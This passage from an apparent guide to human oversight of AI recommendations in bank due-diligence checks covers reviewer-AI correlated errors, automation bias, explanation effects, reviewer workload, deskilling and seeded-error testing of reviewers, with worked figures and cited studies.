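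Control without formal ownership is harder to establish. Suppose a man under American sanctions owns 60 per cent of a shipping company and sells 11 per cent to his brother. He now holds 49 per cent, and if none of the other owners is under sanctions, the company passes the ownership calculation described earlier. An analyst notices that the brother is a dentist with no shipping experience, that the seller lent him the purchase price, and that the seller still negotiates every large contract. None of this is conclusive, but together it suggests that the sale did little to reduce the seller's control.

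Software can do a good part of this work. A lookup can flag the sale if the register keeps old entries, and a second model can identify who signed the loan agreement and contracts. But a person can ask the brother how he arrived at the price and judge whether the answer makes sense.

Documents that are each valid can also be implausible together. An invoice for 60 tonnes of copper cable may have the right format, a real supplier and a correct total, while the shipping document lists a single 20-foot container, which carries less than 30 tonnes. A check of each document on its own finds nothing wrong, but a reviewer who knows the trade will see the problem and probably suspect that the company has inflated the invoice to move money abroad.

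Automated checks have improved most on this kind of error. A written rule can compare the weights once somebody thinks to include that check, and a second model can look for conflicts that nobody listed in advance. Sadowski and Chudziak's models, described earlier, found most of the contradictions in tax cases when asked specifically to look for them. But those were plain contradictions in short texts. A model will have more trouble if the conflict is spread over 300 pages or if finding it requires knowing how much a container holds.

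Rules also go wrong when people apply them to cases they were not written for. A bank might treat any company without employees or revenue after three years as a probable shell company, which exists mainly on paper. The rule works reasonably well for trading companies, but it will also flag a company that a wind-farm developer set up to hold the permits for one site, even though such projects often take years to earn anything. Robodebt had the same defect. Averaging income is harmless for people with a steady wage, but the department extended it to everyone else.

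A lookup helps here only if the bank has already listed the exceptions. A second model can often help, particularly if it receives the rule's purpose along with its text. But a model asked to find exceptions may also find a plausible one for a real shell company, so letting it refer such files to a person would be safer than letting it clear them. If the person agrees that the rule doesn't fit, the bank should change the rule so that the next wind farm doesn't have the same trouble.

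Finally, a specialist may know that a claim is false without looking it up. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote the review, which cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book that did not exist. The Associated Press reported in October that he recognised the error immediately because he knew the supposed author's work and the title was outside her field. The review also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in Amato's case against Robodebt. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model. The department said the review's recommendations had not changed.

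A specialist found these errors, but a fairly simple program could have found them too. A search of library catalogues would not have found the book, and an exact text search of the judgment would not have found the quotation. A bank that buys a report on an acquisition target should run such searches on every reference. These searches will not catch a real source that fails to support the claim, such as a licensing law that does not allow the automatic renewal the report mentions. A second model can compare the claim with the law if it receives the text. Without the text, it may well accept an invented provision that sounds right, and a trade lawyer is still the better check.

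### When a second check adds anything

A second check helps only by catching what the first one missed. In the earlier example of 10,000 company customers, 200 had a disqualifying fact and the AI wrongly cleared 20 of them, or 10 per cent. Suppose a reviewer working alone would miss 20 per cent of such companies, and that these misses are independent of the AI's. The reviewer would then miss 4 of the 20 companies the AI wrongly cleared, so 2 per cent of the 200 would get past both checks.

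The AI's misses and the reviewer's are rarely independent, because a well-hidden owner is hard for anyone to find. If the AI misses 20 of 200 companies and the reviewer misses 60 per cent of those 20, then 12 companies, or 6 per cent of the total, get past both. This can happen without raising the reviewer's overall miss rate.

| | Independent reviewer | Reviewer with similar blind spots |
|---|---|---|
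| Missed among the 20 that the AI missed | 4 | 12 |
| Missed among the 180 that the AI flagged | 36 | 28 |
| Missed in total, of 200 | 40 | 40 |

Two reviewers can each miss 20 per cent of all bad companies even though one lets through three times as many of the AI's mistakes. A bank can't detect this difference by testing them on a general selection of bad files, so it has to test them on files the AI got wrong.

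The general formula for the share that both checks miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the square root is 0.12. A correlation of one third therefore adds 0.04 to the 0.02, which gives the 6 per cent above. At a correlation of two thirds, the result is 10 per cent and the reviewer catches none of the AI's misses.

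The figures of 4 and 12 also hold only if either the AI or the reviewer can stop a file. If the reviewer has the final say on every file and ignores the AI's flags, 40 bad companies get through, twice as many as with the AI alone. A bank that uses a weaker check to catch the mistakes of a stronger one should therefore make it easier to stop a file than to release one. But this also produces more false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly stops 5 per cent of the 9,310 sound companies that the AI cleared will add about 466, which is about 29 for each extra bad company caught if the misses are independent and about 58 if they are correlated.

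Two checks tend to make the same errors when they use the same evidence or method, as Michigan's staff did with the quarterly wages. Reviewers also repeat errors when they see the recommendation first and follow it, which is automation bias. Two models can share errors for similar reasons, especially if they were trained on much of the same text. In Jurayj and colleagues' tax experiment, comparing two different methods removed more errors than running the same method twice.

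The best way to make a second check more independent is probably to give it different evidence. If the model overlooked a shareholder in an annex, a reviewer can discover this by opening the original register extract or calling the customer, but not by reading only the model's summary. A second model would be more useful if it read the scanned page itself instead of the text the first model's parser extracted.

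### Whether overrides improve decisions

Catching an error helps only if the reviewer also overrides the recommendation, and reviewers override correct recommendations too. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best argument for overrides in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula predicts with 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because the accident is too rare for the formula to include and its effect is obvious.

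Meehl was a leading advocate of formulas over expert judgment. Exceptions that justify overriding a formula do occur, but they are uncommon, and people who are free to override it tend to see them too often.

In the due diligence example, the AI cleared 20 bad companies and 9,310 sound ones, so the odds against any one cleared company being bad are about 466 to 1. To conclude that a cleared company is probably bad, a reviewer would need a new fact that is at least 466 times as common among bad companies as among sound ones. A sanctions notice published this morning that names the owner easily meets that standard. An evasive director might be twice as common among bad companies, which would only reduce the odds against to about 233 to 1.

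A reviewer needs much weaker grounds to refer a file for investigation than to refuse it outright. If the bank would accept 100 needless investigations to stop one bad company, the fact needs to be only about five times as common among bad companies as among good ones. An override that asks for more documents is therefore often sensible when a refusal would not be.

Most people seem to override algorithms badly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial and could depart from it. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers evaluated the overrides by comparing judges who received broadly similar cases. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they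 overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking recent events. This resembles Meehl's distinction between a broken leg and a hunch. The finding also suggests that an organisation may gain more by choosing who can override the algorithm than by letting everyone do so, provided it can identify the good reviewers.

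*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better at the task than the AI, and to underperform it when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they mostly tested systems that are now obsolete, and in many of the tasks the person had no information that the AI lacked.

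Later medical studies with language models are more encouraging, but they don't show that doctors improve on a good model. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested 70 clinicians on difficult diagnostic cases. Those with conventional resources averaged 75 per cent. Those who worked with a model averaged 85 per cent if they saw its opinion first and 82 per cent if they gave their own first. The model alone scored 90 per cent, although the difference from the combined scores was not statistically significant. Everything relevant was in the written case, so the clinicians had no chance to notice facts about the patient that the model lacked.

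The roles can also be reversed, with the person deciding and the model checking. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) tested this at clinics in Nairobi with a model from OpenAI, which was involved in the study. The tool reviewed clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, but they could ignore its warnings. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. A bank could use the same arrangement for files that an analyst has to decide anyway.

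Both medical studies used models older than those on sale in late 2026. Newer models will probably leave reviewers fewer errors to find inside the file, while facts from outside it should remain valuable for longer. A bank can apply this by requiring reviewers to name the fact they relied on for each override and where they found it. It can then compare overrides based on new information with those based only on a different weighing of the same documents. The bank will eventually learn something from the conduct of the companies it accepted, but, like the bail researchers, it will never see what the companies it refused would have done with an account.

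## Why reviewers approve wrong recommendations, and what helps

Reviewers can override a wrong recommendation only if they notice the error, and often they don't. The causes include trusting the software too much and having too many files to review, and a remedy for one cause may not help with another.

### Following the machine

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the system did not point it out, and a commission error when they wrongly follow its advice, according to the definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software. For example, an analyst makes an omission error by approving a company because the AI missed its hidden owner, and a commission error by refusing a sound company because the AI flagged it.

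Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review of research on automation bias estimated that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent, compared with no advice. Some later experiments found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

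| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got most of these cases wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because its system made far more mistakes than real ones do and no patient's health depended on the answers. The problem is still serious in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drugs.

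Those were commission errors. Omission errors matter more to a bank that worries about false clearances, and Sánchez also describes a small study of these. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71 per cent when working alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The readers evidently took the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong.

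*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* similarly reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. People are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, or when they are near the end of a shift. A bank's reviewers may therefore be least careful when checking its most accurate model.

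But professionals do not always defer to AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well. One group decided without AI. Another saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans, and a third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.

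The professionals did not rely much on either AI. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the result algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. But the grades still influenced the professionals' choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which shows that reviewers can pass on a system's bias even when they override many of its recommendations.

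The researchers had warned the professionals that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as readily as the fair one. They may have had good reason, because the generic AI was also more accurate and their pay depended on performance. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with suggestions from a simulated AI. Their choices came to mirror the AI's bias.

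Warnings have worked better in flight simulations. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites simulations in which people who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. Making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions also reduced the bias.

The evidence on longer training is less encouraging. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The course was therefore not enough, though the trial cannot show whether it helped, because everyone had taken it. Practice may not be enough either. In an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, researchers report that people did not learn to disregard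 poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. However, the same piece mentions British child-welfare experts who did correct wrong advice.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. This makes the AI's influence easier to measure. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment with online workers, points out that if people see a recommendation first and then agree with it, nobody can tell whether they would have given the same answer without it. With the first answer on record, a bank can count how often reviewers corrected a mistake after seeing the AI's decision and how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

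Whether decisions improve is less clear. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer and then saw the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was different and wrong, participants with experience of AI switched to it 32.3 per cent of the time, and those without did so 40.2 per cent of the time. In the study of 70 clinicians described earlier, those who gave their own opinion first scored slightly lower than those who saw the model's opinion first.

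Committing to an answer can also make people stick to it when it is wrong. In one group in the switching experiment, about 23 per cent kept a wrong answer even though the AI had suggested the right one.

The method also takes time, because the reviewer has to read the documents instead of checking a summary. Some reviewers will resent this and enter a careless first answer, knowing that the AI's answer will follow. A bank can make careless answers harder by asking for a few facts along with the verdict, because a reviewer who hasn't opened the register extract can guess "clear" but is unlikely to guess that a particular owner holds 26 per cent.

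### Explanations that persuade

Many systems show a written explanation with each recommendation, on the assumption that people will recognise bad reasoning. Lane and Boussioux (2025) tested this with 228 evaluators, who made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage ideas for a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, and the effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection.

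The 19-point figure covers everyone who had AI help, with or without a rationale, though it is often quoted as the effect of explanations. A newer version of the paper addresses explanations more directly. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a trade press article, reports that bare recommendations improved decision quality, judged against an independent expert panel. Recommendations with explanations did not, even though evaluators followed them more often. Evaluators who saw explanations became less likely to reject a flawed recommendation and turned down more ideas that the panel would have kept.

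The researchers seem to have started with a more favourable view, since they called an earlier version *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025). That version reported no significant difference on objective criteria between recommendations with and without explanations. Explanations may therefore do most of their harm where the decision rests on personal judgment, as when an analyst assesses whether a company's account of its business makes sense.

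*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) supports the general conclusion. Over 6,400 decisions, participants followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but explanations did not significantly change their accuracy. The most persuasive wording had less effect, perhaps because people found it overdone.

An explanation that makes reviewers more compliant whether or not the AI is right will help when it is right and do harm when it is wrong. In the earlier example, the AI flagged 180 companies with a real problem and 490 sound ones. If explanations led reviewers to uphold 85 per cent of the flags in each group instead of 70 per cent, the bank would turn away 27 more companies with a real problem, but also about 74 more sound ones. An explanation is worth having only if it raises compliance more for correct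 recommendations than for wrong ones. Text explanations barely did so in the switching experiment. Among participants who saw them and had no experience of AI, 76.7 per cent switched to the AI's answer when it was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) identifies another drawback of showing reviewers the model's reasoning, which is that they make less use of their own knowledge. A bank employs reviewers largely for knowledge the model lacks, such as that a company gave up its warehouse in the spring. A fluent explanation of why the documents are in order could lead an analyst to disregard that knowledge.

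People may also avoid useful explanations. In a lending experiment described by Harvard's D3 Institute, about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45 per cent chose to see the reasons behind them. Participants who earned more when loans were repaid were especially likely to avoid the reasons, particularly if they had heard that race and gender could be involved.

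*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations aimed specifically at bias helped in parole decisions. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations, so they knew exactly how biased each recommendation was, which a bank rarely knows about its own model.

A system can show the reviewer the evidence for and against and leave the verdict to them, instead of defending a verdict of its own. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls this evaluative AI and argues that people calibrate their trust better when they aren't pushed toward a single answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared this approach with giving a recommendation in an experiment. People performed about equally well with either, but those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they answered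 yes, and they were no better at telling the cases apart. The participants were lay people, so analysts may behave differently. Showing evidence instead of a recommendation seems to keep reviewers from lowering their standard of proof, but it has not been shown to catch more errors.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

People are bad at finding things that are almost never there. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this for searches of images, and compared them to looking for knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) studied a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's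 *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The paper found a logarithmic relationship between frequency and detection, which means that detection falls by about the same amount each time the frequency halves.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises the usual explanation for why people miss rare targets. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them but also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they need stronger evidence before saying yes. They also stop searching sooner. Both habits are reasonable after hundreds of images in a row with no target, so telling reviewers to concentrate is unlikely to achieve much.

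In the running example, 20 of the 9,330 cleared files are wrong, or about 0.2 per cent, which is only slightly more than the frequency of the rarest items in the game. The detection rates may not apply to company files, because reading a file is slower than scanning a picture. If they did apply, reviewers would catch about 5 of the 20 wrong files at a rate of 27 per cent and about 18 at 92 per cent.

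A bank can make errors more common in the review queue by choosing which files people read. Suppose a rule picks out 1,000 cleared files with warning signs, such as a recent change of owner, and these include 12 of the 20 wrong files, so that errors make up 1.2 per cent of the queue. A reviewer who finds 92 per cent of them will catch 11, compared with 5 from the full queue, after reading about a ninth of the files. Nobody reads the 8 wrong files that the rule missed, so the benefit depends on how well the rule picks out errors. The bank can also add seeded errors to the queue, which gives reviewers more to find and shows how much they miss.

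### Too many files

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director rejected about 60,000 in a month. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of work, compared with 20,000 hours if the doctors had spent four minutes on each.

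Cigna disputes this account in a response published three days after two members filed a class action (Becker's, *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*). Cigna (2023) describes the system as simple software, not AI, that compares the doctor's procedure codes with the diagnoses for which Cigna's published policies cover the procedure. The company says it uses the system for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, and that because the review takes place after treatment, no patient is denied care.

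Cigna's description makes the doctor's role harder to justify. The sign-off adds nothing if the software's rule is always right, and if the rule is sometimes wrong for a particular patient, a doctor who doesn't open the file can't find out. The error rate remains unclear. In another article, ProPublica quotes a congressional letter expressing concern about a reversal rate of about 80 per cent for denials, but the letter does not establish whether that figure was typical of Cigna's commercial plans.

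Less extreme pressure can also affect reviewers' work. A later ProPublica article, republished by the campaign group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for a prior authorization (an approval before treatment). Day, a former reviewer, recalled medical directors telling her that they could not do the cases well in four minutes.

The natural countermeasure is to limit how many files one person may sign off in a day. To set the limit, a bank can time careful reviews of a few dozen typical files and divide the working day by the average time. The limit helps only if surplus files wait or go to someone else when the queue grows. Requiring a minimum time on each screen is a poor substitute, because a reviewer can leave the window open and do something else. Volume limits slow the work, and there is little experimental evidence on what a particular limit achieves,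 so the case for them rests on arithmetic and on accounts like Cigna's.

Reviewers also need to be able to reject a recommendation without being punished for it. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving them that guidance, along with data on their own performance.

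A right to refuse that exists only in the manual will not change this. If a bank measures analysts by completed files, approving a file raises their score and sending it back for more documents lowers it. The bank could count a referral as a completed file and add an option for "I cannot judge this". It should also check that analysts who often refuse do not get worse appraisals because of it. These steps are sensible but, like volume limits, they have not been tested in the way explanations have.

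### Skills that fade

Analysts who rely on AI every day may become worse at the work they are supposed to check. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4 per cent of those in the three months afterwards.

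A fall of six percentage points is worrying, but the study only compared two periods. The patients may have differed, or something else may have changed at the same time.

A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after it was withdrawn. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

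| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors performed significantly differently from how they had before using it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times the original odds (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a moderate loss is still possible.

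Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. But a bank's analysts are more like the Polish doctors, because they use the AI most days and have to manage without it when the system is down or when they are meant to be checking it.

Sánchez proposes testing the idea of regular audits of how well clinicians work without AI. A bank could give its analysts some complete files with no AI output. This would keep them in practice and require little beyond the extra reading time, although nobody knows how many files are enough. Twenty files a month would reveal only a very large drop in one analyst's skill, since the Polish study needed about 650 to 800 examinations in each period to detect its six-point fall.

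### Reviewers who disagree

A customer's result can also depend on which analyst gets the file. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same risks independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent. At that level, one underwriter might set a premium of $9,500 and another $16,700 for the same risk.

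Doctors vary widely too. Before any of the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial used AI, the share of examinations in which each found a growth of at least 5 millimetres ranged from 11.6 to 37.3 per cent. Differences between their patients may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

Adding a second reviewer does not always help with disagreement or automation bias. *Check the box!* cites a flight simulation in which crews who decided together were just as prone to automation bias as people who decided alone. This may be partly because people defer to each other as well as to machines. Sánchez mentions an experiment in which wrong advice impaired doctors' diagnoses to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved the file may approve it too. Both reviewers should therefore work from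 the original documents without seeing each other's decision, and a third person can settle any disagreement.

This roughly doubles the cost of review, and a person may not be the best second check. A Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, also described by Sánchez, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard reading by two people. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common. The AI could point to a spot on an image that the reader could check in seconds, whereas checking whether a company is a front for somebody else takes much longer.

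Written reasons can at least show why two reviewers disagree. Sánchez endorses a recommendation that clinicians be able to justify following or rejecting an AI's advice with a reason other than that the AI gave it. The flight simulations suggest that responsibility for accuracy reduces automation bias. Having to give reasons may have a similar effect, but that is an inference. Reviewers will find writing reasons tedious, and the easiest way to do it is to copy the AI's explanation. A document and page number are quicker for an honest reviewer to provide and harder to fake.

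Reviewers should have to give a written reason for approvals as well as overrides. If only overrides require one, reviewers in a hurry have an incentive to approve the recommendation.

### A review screen for one file

Suppose the trading company applying for an account is the one from the earlier ownership example. A woman holds 26 per cent of it through two other companies, but the model missed her stake in the second, which appears only in an annex to the register extract, and calculated 18 per cent. It therefore did not treat her as a beneficial owner, and nobody has checked her name against the sanctions lists. The direct shareholdings add up to 100 per cent, the file passes the exit check, and the AI recommends clearing it.

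The screen below puts the measures with some evidence behind them into a workable order. The combination as a whole is untested.

| Step | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer must record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The application and the original documents, with a mark beside any that the reviewer has not opened. No summary, rating or recommendation | Every owner above 25 per cent, with the calculation and page numbers, and a provisional decision. The system then locks this entry |
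| 2 | The facts the model extracted, each next to the passage it came from. The screen highlights any difference from the reviewer's entry | Which version is right. Here, the woman's stake is 26 per cent, according to the annex |
| 3 | The results of the sanctions and news searches, and the evidence for and against accepting the company | Any check that is missing. Here, nobody has screened the woman's name |
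| 4 | The AI's recommendation to clear the file. Its written explanation stays closed unless the reviewer opens it | Whether the reviewer agrees, and whether they opened the explanation |
| 5 | Four equally prominent choices: accept, refuse, ask for more information, or "I cannot judge this" | The final decision, the fact it rests on, where that fact is, and the reason for any change from step 1 |

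In this case the reviewer asks for the woman's identity documents and sends her name for screening. The record shows that the reviewer found her before the AI recommended clearing the file, so the bank can correct the extraction step and look for other files with annexes. If the bank wants a second opinion, another analyst starts at step 1 without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's entries.

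The order of the steps matters most for the annex. If the screen opened with "Ownership: no beneficial owner above 25 per cent. Recommendation: clear", the reviewer would have little reason to look at an annex at the end of a long extract. The screen should also have no button for approving several files at once.

The reviewer may still miss the annex. Both calculations would then give 18 per cent, and step 2 would highlight nothing. The only protection left would be the mark beside an unopened document, so the system should not accept a final decision until the reviewer has opened every document. The system can't prevent an analyst with sixty files to finish that day from opening the attachments without reading them, and the analyst will soon learn to do so.

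## Testing whether review works

A bank that has built a good review screen still needs to know whether its reviewers catch wrong recommendations. The easiest figures to collect are how often reviewers override the AI and how long they spend on each file, but the bank can't tell from either figure alone.

### Override rates and review times

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system, or the system may usually have been right. The invented figures below, each for 1,000 files, show how little we can learn from the override rate.

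| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Poor AI, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 15 | 5 | 2% | 90 |
| Poor AI, careful reviewer | 120 | 120 | 0 | 12% | 0 |
| Accurate AI, poor reviewer | 20 | 10 | 110 | 12% | 120 |

In the last row, the AI made 20 mistakes and the reviewer turned them into 120.

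The override rate is more useful alongside a separate measurement of the AI's errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, points out that someone who never overrides a system with known errors is not reviewing. But when errors are rare, it takes a long time to detect this. In the running example, 20 of 9,330 cleared files are wrong, so a reviewer who approved 1,000 of them without looking would miss only about two errors. A reviewer can also have the right override rate while overriding the wrong files. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases as well as counting corrections.

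Review times can identify reviews that were too short to be careful, such as the average of 1.2 seconds that ProPublica reported at Cigna, but an analyst who had a file open for twenty minutes may not have been reading it. Comparing times across files is somewhat more informative. If an analyst spends four minutes on every file, whether it has two pages or two hundred, the bank should ask why.

### The seeded-error test

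To measure detection directly, the bank needs files whose correct result it already knows. It can take closed files, replace the AI's output with a wrong one, and put them back in the queue.

The seeded errors should resemble mistakes that the AI has actually made, such as overlooking an owner in an annex or confusing the customer with a namesake. They should also be matters of fact, because a bank that seeds debatable errors will be measuring differences of opinion. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians rated the same 50 decisions by a medical AI and often disagreed about whether a decision contained an error. Their agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

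Some of the errors should be omissions. A review of AI-drafted clinical notes, *For the record*, suggests that omissions are particularly hard to notice because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. Software may have the same difficulty. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together they caught 93, and the other seven were omissions.

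The bank then mixes the files into reviewers' ordinary work. Reviewers can know that tests take place, but they should not be able to predict when or tell which files are tests. Each file therefore needs a recent date and a plausible customer. The bank should also insert some old files with correct AI output, to measure false alarms.

The reviewer's actions on a seeded file must not take effect. A marker hidden from the reviewer should block the account opening, any letter to the customer, any report to the authorities and any request for documents. Without the block on document requests, a real company may receive questions about an application it never made. Someone should test the block before the first seeded file goes in. Once the reviewer has decided, the system can reveal the test. The bank should then keep the file out of its business statistics and the model's training data.

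An error counts as caught only if the final decision is right, or if the reviewer sends the file back for a reason that would expose the error. Suppose the reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, or 70 per cent. The bank can calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval with Wilson's formula, where $\hat p$ is the share caught, $n$ is the number of errors and $z$ is 1.96:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

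This gives a catch rate of about 56 to 81 per cent. At those rates, reviewers who read every cleared file would catch 11 to 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The total may also hide large differences between types of error.

| Type of error | Caught | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread figure | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| Wrong person matched | 12 of 15 | 80% | 55–93% |
| Owner missing | 5 of 15 | 33% | 15–58% |
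| All | 35 of 50 | 70% | 56–81% |

These reviewers are good at checking figures and poor at finding missing owners. If the bank had seeded only misread figures, it would have reported a catch rate of 90 per cent. The size of the errors also affects the catch rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44 per cent of the planted errors, while objecting to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of the errors when the rating was two points off and 55 per cent when it was four points off.

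### Why seeding can overstate detection

Seeding makes errors more common and therefore easier to find. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants missed 30 per cent of targets that appeared 1 per cent of the time, 16 per cent of those that appeared 10 per cent of the time, and 7 per cent of those that appeared half the time. Adding 50 wrong files to a year's 9,330 cleared files would raise the share of errors from about 0.2 to 0.75 per cent. If all 50 were added in one month, that month's share would rise to about 6 per cent.

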